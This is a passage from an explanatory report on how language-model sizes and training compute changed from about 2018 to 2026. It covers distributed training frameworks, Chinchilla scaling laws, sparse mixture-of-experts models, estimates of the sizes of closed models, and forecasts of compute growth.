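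They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000. Because the test uses the widest gap anywhere, it accounts for Jones having already spotted this one. But 10,000 draws are too few to count an event that rare, so the figure presumably depends on the shape of the simulated distribution. The simulation also assumes one growth rate for all systems. The regressions show that growth changed around 2018 and differed between fields, so the low probability may mean that the assumed trend is wrong.

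The result for language models alone is much weaker. Of the 71 models, 12 were above the gap, and the probability was 0.02. For a mixed group of other systems, the probability was 0.23. A probability of 0.02 is suggestive, but an analyst who tests several subsets will sometimes get such a result by luck.

Some models did fall within the range. Anthropic had trained a model with 52 billion parameters, but it did not meet the criteria for the dataset. PaLM had a version with 62 billion and HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, had one with 39 billion, but the dataset kept only the largest version from each paper. Developers could evidently train models of this size, which leaves open why so few chose it for their main model.

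### Possible causes of the gap

Villalobos and colleagues point out that above about 20 billion parameters, a model no longer fits in the GPU memory of one server during training, and splitting it across servers takes engineering work. Much of that work is the same for 25 billion parameters as for 175 billion, so a team that has done it gains little by stopping just past the threshold.

This explanation gives frameworks the largest role, but the evidence for it is mixed. Villalobos and colleagues are confident that the threshold exists, but the practitioners they wrote to did not name it as a major factor. The sample was small; their acknowledgements list seven people who answered questions. The threshold also applies mainly to GPU servers, because fast links join all the chips in a TPU pod. Yet five of the 14 large language models in the paper's list used TPUs, including PaLM and Gopher,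 and Google's main models skipped the same size range.

Size also determines whether a finished model can run on a single GPU. In 16-bit numbers, 20 billion parameters take 40 GB and can fit on one large GPU, while 40 billion would fill an 80 GB GPU and leave no room for anything else. EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta and BigScience also wanted to make large models widely available, but both built models that need many GPUs to run.

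Jones attributed the gap to a move from rented cloud computers to purpose-built systems, which he estimated would cost about £100 million to build and £10 million a year to power. However, he had no separate record of which models used such systems and inferred it from the gap, so the gap cannot also be evidence for his explanation. Villalobos and colleagues found that most models on both sides of the gap used chips available from cloud services. Some large models, including Megatron-Turing NLG, did use supercomputers, but Smith and colleagues describe a Microsoft cloud cluster as powerful enough for models of the same class.

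Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all published notable models below 20 billion parameters and above 70 billion, so unequal access to computing power does not explain why they avoided the sizes in between. It could explain a gap in model size between rich companies and everyone else.

Villalobos and colleagues consider rivalry with GPT-3 the best-supported explanation for the gap in model sizes. Anyone who wanted to beat GPT-3 at generating text had to build a comparably large model or find a better training method, while anyone with another goal could use a much smaller model. Most large models in their list set records in English or Chinese text generation, while the smaller ones introduced new methods or served other tasks and languages. They say they classified the models quickly, from abstracts. Rivalry should also have produced gaps after earlier jumps in size, but none followed Word2vec,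 a 2013 language system ten times as large as its predecessors. They suggest that GPT-3 differed because it was expensive and because researchers by then had scaling laws that led them to expect better performance from larger models.

### What the frameworks made possible

Every record-size dense model from November 2018 on depended on dividing model states among chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, even an 80 GB A100 can hold at most 5 billion parameters if each chip must store a full copy of the model states. Model size grew by 3.7 orders of magnitude from GPT to PaLM. Larger chip memory could have accounted for about 1.6 of them, and the other 2.0 required software that divides the model.

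In ITPro's *Microsoft unveils 'largest ever' AI natural language model*, Microsoft scientist Corby Rosset credited DeepSpeed and ZeRO with breakthroughs without which "this work would not be possible". But according to Microsoft's published comparison, a model of about that size could be trained without DeepSpeed, though it needed four times as many GPUs for the same batch size.

The order of events is weak evidence that frameworks caused the growth, because a record model cannot appear before the software that trains it, whatever the reason for building either. Often the same team built both and published them together, as with Mesh-TensorFlow, GPipe and Megatron-LM. BigDATAwire (2020) reports that Microsoft created DeepSpeed specifically to reduce the time and cost of training large models. The developers first wanted a larger model, and built the framework as part of that project.

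Researchers wanted larger models before the frameworks existed. In 2016 Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that their best models were the largest they could fit in GPU memory. Shoeybi and colleagues began Megatron-LM because language models were approaching the memory limits of accelerators, and Huang and colleagues wrote of an "ever-increasing demand" for tools for scaling networks easily.

Frameworks had a clearer effect on how many groups could train a model as large as an earlier record holder. BigScience used open software to train BLOOM, which was about the size of GPT-3. BLOOM's documentation, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists Megatron-DeepSpeed and 384 A100s in 48 servers, with four more servers in reserve. OpenAI had used 10,000 V100s two years earlier. Newer chips and a much longer run explain part of the difference in chip count, but BigScience did not have to invent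 a way to split the model across chips.

Some accounts overstate the software's role. PaLM is a dense model with 540 billion parameters, and Pathways is the system that distributed its training, but *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) attributes the model's size to the sparsity of Pathways.

### Capacity ahead of use

If software had been the main constraint, developers would have trained models close to the largest size it could handle. For most of the period they trained much smaller ones:

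| System | Largest dense model run | Largest dense model already trained | Ratio | First trained dense model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe, 2019 | 83.9 billion | 6 billion | 14 | GPT-3, about 10 months later |
| ZeRO, May 2020 | 170 billion | 17 billion | 10 | GPT-3, the same month |
| Megatron-LM with combined methods, April 2021 | 1,008 billion | 280 billion | 3.6 | None by April 2022 |
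| ZeRO-Infinity, 2021 | 32,000 billion | 280 billion | 114 | None by April 2022 |

These ratios overstate how much larger developers could have made their models. Even if a model fits in memory, training it may still be unstable or too expensive, and ZeRO-Infinity's largest model would have taken decades to train.

Available computing power determined the target model size for at least one framework. A trillion-parameter model would have taken too long to train, so Rajbhandari and colleagues first built only the parts of ZeRO needed for about 100 billion parameters, which they considered feasible on the hardware of the time.

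Computing power was not always the limit either. In December 2019 Google trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, for 30 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, the same compute could have trained a dense model with 62 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3. Google had already run a model larger than 62 billion parameters with GPipe. GPT-3 used only 2.8 times as much compute as Meena but had 67 times as many parameters.

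Training instability might have prevented Google from building such a model. But how developers chose to spend their compute probably mattered more. A month after Google trained Meena, Kaplan and colleagues advised training larger models on relatively little data, and OpenAI followed that advice with GPT-3.

### Money, chips and scaling laws

Epoch AI later separated the growth in training compute of leading models since 2018 into its components. The shares below follow from the median growth rates:

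| Component | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 38% |
| Length of training | 1.53-fold | 31% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 25% |
| Utilization | 1.1-fold | 7% |

Utilization is the component that frameworks improve directly. Its share could be from 0 to 12 percent, an estimate based on only 22 models. Frameworks also let developers use more chips to train one model. Crediting frameworks with the entire increase in chips would raise their share to about 45 percent, but that would overstate their role, because data parallelism already worked on 1,024 GPUs in 2017 and using more chips also required more money.

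Even a large gain in efficiency would have a modest effect on model size. Utilization rose from 21 percent for GPT-3 to 46 percent for PaLM, which gives 2.2 times as much useful compute from the same chips and training time. If the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, as Kaplan and colleagues proposed, the model could be about 1.8 times as large, whereas PaLM was 4,600 times as large as GPT.

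Differences between fields are also evidence against the frameworks being the main cause. GPipe could split image networks as well as transformers, and Huang and colleagues ran an image network with 1.8 billion parameters. Yet Villalobos and colleagues found that vision models grew much more slowly than language models after 2018. They place the acceleration in model size in mid-2018, a few months before GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow appeared, though the data are too scattered for a regression to date it that precisely. An earlier analysis had found that training compute accelerated in 2015. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that model size accelerated later because interest moved to language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

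In another analysis, Epoch AI suggests that early growth in compute came from developers who saw that deep learning improved with scale and spent more on GPU clusters. It suggests that growth slowed beyond about 10²² FLOP because developers then needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this account, but it fits the table, where T5, at 4 × 10²² FLOP, and every later record needed hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks.

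The frameworks were necessary for most of the growth in size, but they explain little of its timing or speed. Developers built them because they already wanted larger models, and the frameworks then made those models cheaper and easier for others to reproduce. The largest single jump, to GPT-3, followed from a new view of how to allocate compute and from OpenAI's access to 10,000 GPUs.

According to *Scaling AI*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, trillion-parameter models had seemed "just around the corner" until 2022, when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more data, outperformed larger ones. After that, the best models often had fewer parameters than their predecessors, although the software for training larger ones was still available.

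## 2022 to 2026: more training data, smaller models, then growth through sparse ones

In March 2022, a month before Google announced PaLM, DeepMind published evidence that the largest language models had too many parameters for the compute spent on them. For the next two and a half years, developers mostly trained smaller models on much more text. The largest disclosed sizes then rose to 2.8 trillion parameters in 2026, but in sparse models, which use only a few percent of their parameters on each token.

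### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways:

- Training curves: they trained models of each size for four different lengths and noted which combination had the lowest loss for each amount of compute.
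- Fixed budgets: they chose nine amounts of compute and varied the model size within each. Very small and very large models both did worse than one in between.
- Fitted formula: they fitted an equation for the loss to all the runs.

The best model size N and number of tokens D grow as powers of the compute, N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b. The table compares their exponents with those of Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 scaling laws had guided GPT-3:

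| Method | a | b | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2-fold |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1-fold |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9-fold |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4-fold |

Data should therefore grow about as fast as the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so the best size is

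N ≈ √(C/120)

By this rule, the record models of 2020 and 2021 were three to six times too large for their compute:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best use of the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion on 1.0 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion on 1.3 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion on 1.7 trillion |

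To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's own Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla scored higher, often by a wide margin:

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% | – |
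| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | – | – |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 83.7% | 79.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| LAMBADA, last words of passages | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% | 76.6% |

Gopher outperformed Chinchilla on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. A panel of forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, and Chinchilla exceeded that score more than a year early.

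Besides changing the model's size and the amount of data, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a variant of the Adam optimizer that gave better results, split text into tokens slightly differently, and kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters, which it had not done for Gopher. Some of the gain probably came from these changes. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

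Chinchilla's smaller size eased the memory problem that distributed training frameworks had been built to solve. At 16 bytes per parameter, its model states take 1.1 TB, enough to fill 14 A100s with 80 GB each, whereas Gopher's would fill 56. Chinchilla took as much computation to train as Gopher, so it still needed a large cluster, but developers could split each copy of a model this size over fewer chips.

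Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a dense model with a trillion parameters would best be trained on 21 trillion tokens, which would take 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 200 times the compute used for Gopher. NVIDIA had shown in 2021 that its software could run a model of that size, but the new estimate implied that nobody yet had enough compute to make training one worthwhile.

### Why the earlier scaling law favoured larger models

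Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the loss improves as the updates become smaller. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues planned this decline for the same number of tokens in every run, then used losses from partway through a run as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to end there.

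This made short training look less effective than it is. At small compute budgets, a smaller model trained for longer therefore seemed best. The error mostly disappeared at large budgets, so the best model size appeared to rise faster with compute than it does.

Kaplan and colleagues also relied on smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the models in DeepMind's analysis had more than 500 million. The best model size grows slightly more slowly with compute at larger budgets, so a straight line fitted to small models overestimates the best size at those budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that their own estimates may be too high for the same reason.

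Their fitted formula had a problem of its own. It gives the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data. Minimizing L for a fixed value of 6ND gives the exponent a = β/(α + β). For Gopher's compute, this method gave an estimated optimal size of 40 billion parameters, compared with 67 billion from the training curves. The reported 80 percent interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, is implausibly narrow for about 400 runs.

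In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original parameters fitted the data poorly and that the reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Their corrected fit gave an exponent close to 0.5 and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The error had affected only the fitted formula, and correcting it brought all three methods into agreement, which strengthened the main conclusion.

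### Training beyond the optimum

Training on 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute. This ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the finished model, which is about two operations per parameter for each token. A developer who expects many users can save money by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

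The loss formula shows how much extra training this takes. Suppose both exponents are 0.35, close to the corrected fit. At the optimum, the terms for model size and data are then equal. Halving the model multiplies the size term by 2^0.35 ≈ 1.27, so the data term must fall to 0.73 of its previous value to keep the loss the same. That takes (1/0.73)^(1/0.35) ≈ 2.5 times as many tokens. The table gives costs relative to the optimal model:

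| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2.5 | 100 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 16 | 1,300 | 4.1 | 0.25 |

Halving the model from its optimal size while keeping the same loss adds 25 percent to the training compute. The compute saved when the model is used makes up for this once it has processed about 1.5 times as many tokens as were in the optimal model's training set, or 2.1 trillion for a model like Chinchilla. Training compute rises steeply as the model shrinks further, and a model less than about a seventh of the optimal size could never reach the same loss with any amount of data.

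Meta's open models Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) both came in a version with 70 billion parameters, but Meta increased the training data from 2 trillion to about 15 trillion tokens, or from 29 tokens per parameter to over 200. Training compute at this size therefore rose more than sevenfold.

### GPT-4 and its smaller successors

OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4 (March 2023). Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts it at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Press reports have given other totals, such as about 1 trillion in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. GPT-4 is widely reported to be a mixture-of-experts model, so its active parameter count would be much lower than its total.

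Erdil estimated that by December 2024 the leading models were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. The clearest evidence came from open models, whose sizes anyone can check. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

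For closed models, Erdil inferred size from price and speed:

| Model | Output tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Up to about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 |

Speed depends on size because the chips must read the model's parameters from memory each time they generate a token. Sixteen NVIDIA H200 GPUs can together read about 77 TB per second. If GPT-4's parameters took one byte each and the users' requests together needed all the experts, each read would take 23 milliseconds, so no user could receive more than about 43 tokens per second. For a model an eighth as large, the limit would be about 340, before delays from arithmetic and communication.

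Price limits how much hardware a company can use to increase speed. Erdil assumed that an H200 costs $3 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, each GPU must generate at least 83 tokens per second, summed over all its users, to cover that cost. Serving fewer users at once makes each response faster but raises the cost of every token.

Erdil compared OpenAI's speed and price with a model of this trade-off and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It depends on OpenAI's profit margin, hardware and software, none of which outsiders can see. It also relies on an assumed size for GPT-4, so any error in that size carries over to GPT-4o. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker still, because a model as large as GPT-4, sold at cost, could have the same speed and price.

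Erdil gives several reasons for the shrinkage. Chinchilla's scaling laws, which replaced Kaplan's, favoured smaller models, and the surge in demand after ChatGPT made overtraining worthwhile. Companies also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, for example by training on text the larger model has written. Erdil thought both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably been made this way.

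Reasoning models added to the pressure to make generation fast and cheap. If a model writes ten tokens of intermediate reasoning for every token the user sees, generating text at reading speed is no longer enough. Companies could also spend compute on generating better training text, which increases the total cost of training without making the model larger.

Adopting Chinchilla's ratio could shrink models only once, and Erdil expected sizes to recover with the next generation. Not every developer adopted synthetic data. Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model describes pre-training (the main phase of training on text) without any data generated by language models.

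### The return to growth

Sizes rose again mainly through mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) had 671 billion parameters. Later models with disclosed sizes were up to four times as large:

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
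| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | 2.9% |

MAI-Base-2 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, so at 16 bytes per parameter its model states would take 45 TB. But it uses fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-3 on each token. No model in the table with a known active parameter count comes close to PaLM's 540 billion, or to the 405 billion of Llama 3.1, the large dense model Meta released in July 2024.

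Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 after finishing its pre-training. 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, told employees it was better than the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had taken a quarter of the training compute. Suleyman based this on private tests and on technical information Microsoft has as OpenAI's partner. OpenAI has not published the figures outsiders would need to check the comparison. If it is fair, size and training compute no longer predict each other well, even among leading models.

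### Musk's statements about Grok

Elon Musk has described models larger than any in the table. In November 2025 he told investors that Grok 5, then in training, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as either Grok 3 or Grok 4. In April 2026, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), he said the Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not specify which would become Grok 5.

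These figures describe models in training. Grok 5 missed its planned release in the first quarter of 2026 and was still unreleased in early December. SpaceX confirmed in May that Grok 5 was training at Colossus II, in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026), but the quoted passage does not include the model's size.

Meanwhile Musk's company worked with much smaller models. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that V9-Medium, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, finished training at about three times the size of the model in production in June 2026. The production model would therefore have had about half a trillion parameters, a sixth of the size Musk gave for Grok 4. V9-Medium became Grok 4.5. In July, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), Musk said that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion parameters and run almost as fast.

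If all these statements are accurate, the Grok models shrank after Grok 4 and then grew again, the same pattern that Erdil described for OpenAI, but about two years later. But the statements all come from Musk, and none includes the number of active parameters.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them from how many obscure facts each model can state correctly. A model has to store facts such as the year a small museum opened, because it cannot work them out as it can the answer to a reasoning problem. Earlier experiments suggest that networks can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

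The test began with 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask for the founding year of an institution, or for a computer scientist's research field and one example of their work. Li assigned questions to levels by giving them to six models of increasing size. A question belongs to a level if that level's model answers it and the next smaller model does not. An audit later removed 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name.

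Li then tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of size. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. Li's published estimates correspond to

accuracy ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 percent of the questions correctly, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. A change of one percentage point in accuracy would change the estimate by about 16 percent.

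When Li predicted the size of each open model from the other 92, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90 percent interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in both directions:

| Model | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
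| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.9 trillion | 0.3 to 2.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2 trillion | 0.07 to 0.8 trillion |

Estimates above a trillion parameters are less certain than these intervals suggest, because only two open models that large were available for the fit. Later versions of Opus more often decline to answer when unsure, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the low figure for Claude Opus 4.8 probably does not mean that Anthropic's models shrank. Estimates for cautious models are therefore lower bounds.

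The results also depend on how the test is scored. Li's original version estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 720 billion for GPT-4o, according to *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. That version subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero. The floor at zero mostly helped small models, which guess wrongly on hard questions. This flattened the fitted line, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. The critique also found that about 10 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li's revision dropped the penalty, removed faulty questions and halved the estimate for GPT-5.5.

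Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 lies within the revised method's interval. The method gives about 620 billion parameters for GPT-4, based on its reported accuracy of 68.6 percent, and about 390 billion for GPT-4o, based on 65.4 percent. Erdil's figures of 1.8 trillion and 200 billion are within a factor of 3.2 of these, but they give GPT-4o about a ninth of GPT-4's parameters, while Li's test gives it more than half. Distillation and better training data may have let GPT-4o store more facts than earlier models of its size, or one of the size estimates may be wrong.

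Li's data also suggest why developers returned to larger models after small ones had caught up on benchmarks. Among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Knowledge of obscure facts rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in factual accuracy, compared with 41 percent for active parameters. Adding experts therefore seems to increase a model's knowledge with little extra computation, as Google's Switch models had suggested in 2021.

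### Chip counts and training software

The number of chips available for the largest runs kept rising after model sizes fell:

| Model | Year | Accelerators | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 chips | 540 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 405 billion |
| MAI-1-preview | 2025 | About 15,000 H100s | Not disclosed |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Cluster of about 200,000 GPUs | Not disclosed |
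| MAI-Base-1 | 2026 | 8,192 B200s | About 34 billion (calculated) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | 49 billion |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2026 | 16,000 GB200 GPUs (reported) | 80 billion |

The rise is uneven. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral needed only 4,000 GPUs for about two months. But its Blackwell GPUs are much faster than the chips of 2022. At peak 16-bit speed, each does about as much arithmetic as seven A100s, so the cluster was comparable to about 28,000 A100s.

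The figure for Grok 4 is the size of xAI's Colossus cluster, so it is an upper limit for any single run. The company used the cluster for the main training and later reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers). A data centre may also divide its chips among many jobs. Colossus II is used to train several Grok models, while SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic. 新智元 reports that the rental agreements cover about 325,000 GPUs.

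Developers used the additional computing power mainly to process more text. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1, on 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as GPT-3. Lockwood calculates that this took 459 hours of productive computing, or about 2,200 tokens per second on each GPU. With the reported utilization of 20 percent and a peak of 2.25 quadrillion operations per second per GPU, C ≈ 6ND gives about 34 billion active parameters. MAI-Base-2 reportedly trained for 38 days, or about 610,000 GPU-days. PaLM took about 350,000 chip-days, although it had more than six times as many active parameters.

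For Llama 3.1, Meta still used the combination of methods that NVIDIA had recommended in 2021. It split each layer over the eight GPUs of a server and divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages. With 128 copies, this accounts for all 16,384 GPUs:

8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384

Meta also divided the model states among the copies, as in ZeRO, and reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent. The training set had 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 120 times as much as GPT-3. Of the 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 were planned, for reasons such as software updates. GPU faults, including faulty GPU memory, caused nearly 60 percent of the unplanned ones. The run was still productive more than 90 percent of the time because automatic tools handled almost all the restarts.

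Microsoft achieved a similar share on MAI-Base-1 with its own framework, YOLO. Of 510 hours, 51 were unproductive. Lockwood attributes 18 of those hours to saving checkpoints, network problems, memory pressure and hardware failures, 14 to restarting and 6.5 to repeating lost work. YOLO shortens the interruption for each checkpoint by copying the model states to the servers' main memory during a training step. A background process then sends them to storage while the GPUs continue training (jianyuh, 2026).

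Reinforcement learning divides a cluster differently. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning run for MAI-Thinking-1, 4,096 GPUs ran the model to generate answers, and only 768 updated it.

Musk's company also replaced its framework. According to 新智元, the company's engineers and some who had written software for SpaceX's satellites and rockets spent six to eight months rewriting the training, reinforcement learning and inference programs in C and C++.

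## How far the trend can be extrapolated

A forecaster who in 2022 extended the rising trends in model size to December 2026 would have overestimated the size of the largest disclosed model by a factor of 40 to 3,000. Training compute has stayed much closer to its trend. It therefore works better to forecast compute and convert it into a model size, although the conversion has become less reliable since 2022.

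### Extending the size trend from PaLM

PaLM had 540 billion parameters in April 2022, four years and eight months before December 2026. The growth rates that Villalobos and colleagues fitted to models from 2018 to 2022 give very different forecasts for that period:

| Growth rate applied to PaLM | Forecast for December 2026 | Compared with the largest disclosed model (2.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
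| 0.9 OOM per year (all systems) | 8,600 trillion | About 3,000 times too high |
| 0.5 OOM per year (systems below 20 billion parameters) | 120 trillion | About 40 times too high |
| 0 (systems above 70 billion) | 0.54 trillion | 5 times too low |

The flat trend did best, although it explained none of the variation in the data it came from. Its reported range of −0.4 to 0.2 orders of magnitude per year included the actual growth from PaLM to the 2.8-trillion-parameter models, which was 0.15. But that range covers everything from 7 billion to 4.6 trillion parameters, so the success is less impressive than it looks.

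The comparison also mixes a dense model with sparse ones. PaLM is still the largest disclosed dense model, so growth among dense models since 2022 is zero. Among sparse models, total parameters rose only 1.8-fold between Switch-C in January 2021 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, or 0.05 orders of magnitude per year. If the comparison started from Alibaba's M6-10T, total parameters would show a decline. Active parameters grew much faster, from about 1.5 billion in Switch-C to 80 billion in Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, or 0.3 orders of magnitude per year.

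Developers may have larger models that they have not disclosed. Elon Musk has spoken of a 10-trillion-parameter model in training, and Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, based on the model's knowledge of obscure facts, ranges up to 15 trillion. Even 15 trillion would mean growth of only 0.31 orders of magnitude per year since PaLM.

### Forecasts of training compute

The best-known forecast from this period is in OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (May 2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. OpenAI attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years and warned against being confident that it would stop in the short term.

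Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected five more years of this growth "using only today's proven hardware technologies" (quoted in Carey, 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*).

Growth fell below the trend almost at once. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of October 2017, used 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days of compute by Carey's figure. GPT-3 used about 3,640 in 2020, which was twice as much after 31 months, while the trend implied an increase of several hundred times. By the end of 2021, the trend implied just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, but Megatron-Turing NLG had used about 10,000. Epoch AI later found signs that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018.

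AlphaGo Zero was a poor end point for a trend because it learned from games against itself, which many chips can play separately at the same time. OpenAI called it the most visible public example of massive parallelism and thought that many other applications could already run at that scale. But language models could not use thousands of chips this way, so their developers first had to work out how to split the models across chips and train with larger batches.

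Carey calculated how soon the trend would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, and the US government $200 billion. Companies could therefore sustain the trend for about 3.7 to 4.6 years, and the government for 4.9 to 6.0 years. A thousandfold improvement in hardware would add only three or four years, so Carey put the overall limit at ten years.

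The calculation mistakenly treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens the limits by less than a tenth. Carey presented the limits as upper bounds, and they held, since the trend broke long before any company had to spend $20 billion on one model.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew a different conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown faster than people thought, then each unit of compute had contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth would end sooner. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow soon and to disappoint. Compute growth did slow, but the forecast about progress held up less well. In 2022 Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher and passed a score on the MMLU exam questions that forecasters had not expected for another year.

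Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the affordability calculation with newer prices. At the rate for Google's TPUs, a petaFLOP/s-day cost about $450, so a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. At that rate, the cost of staying on the trend line would pass the annual cost of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy, in October 2024, and US gross domestic product in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

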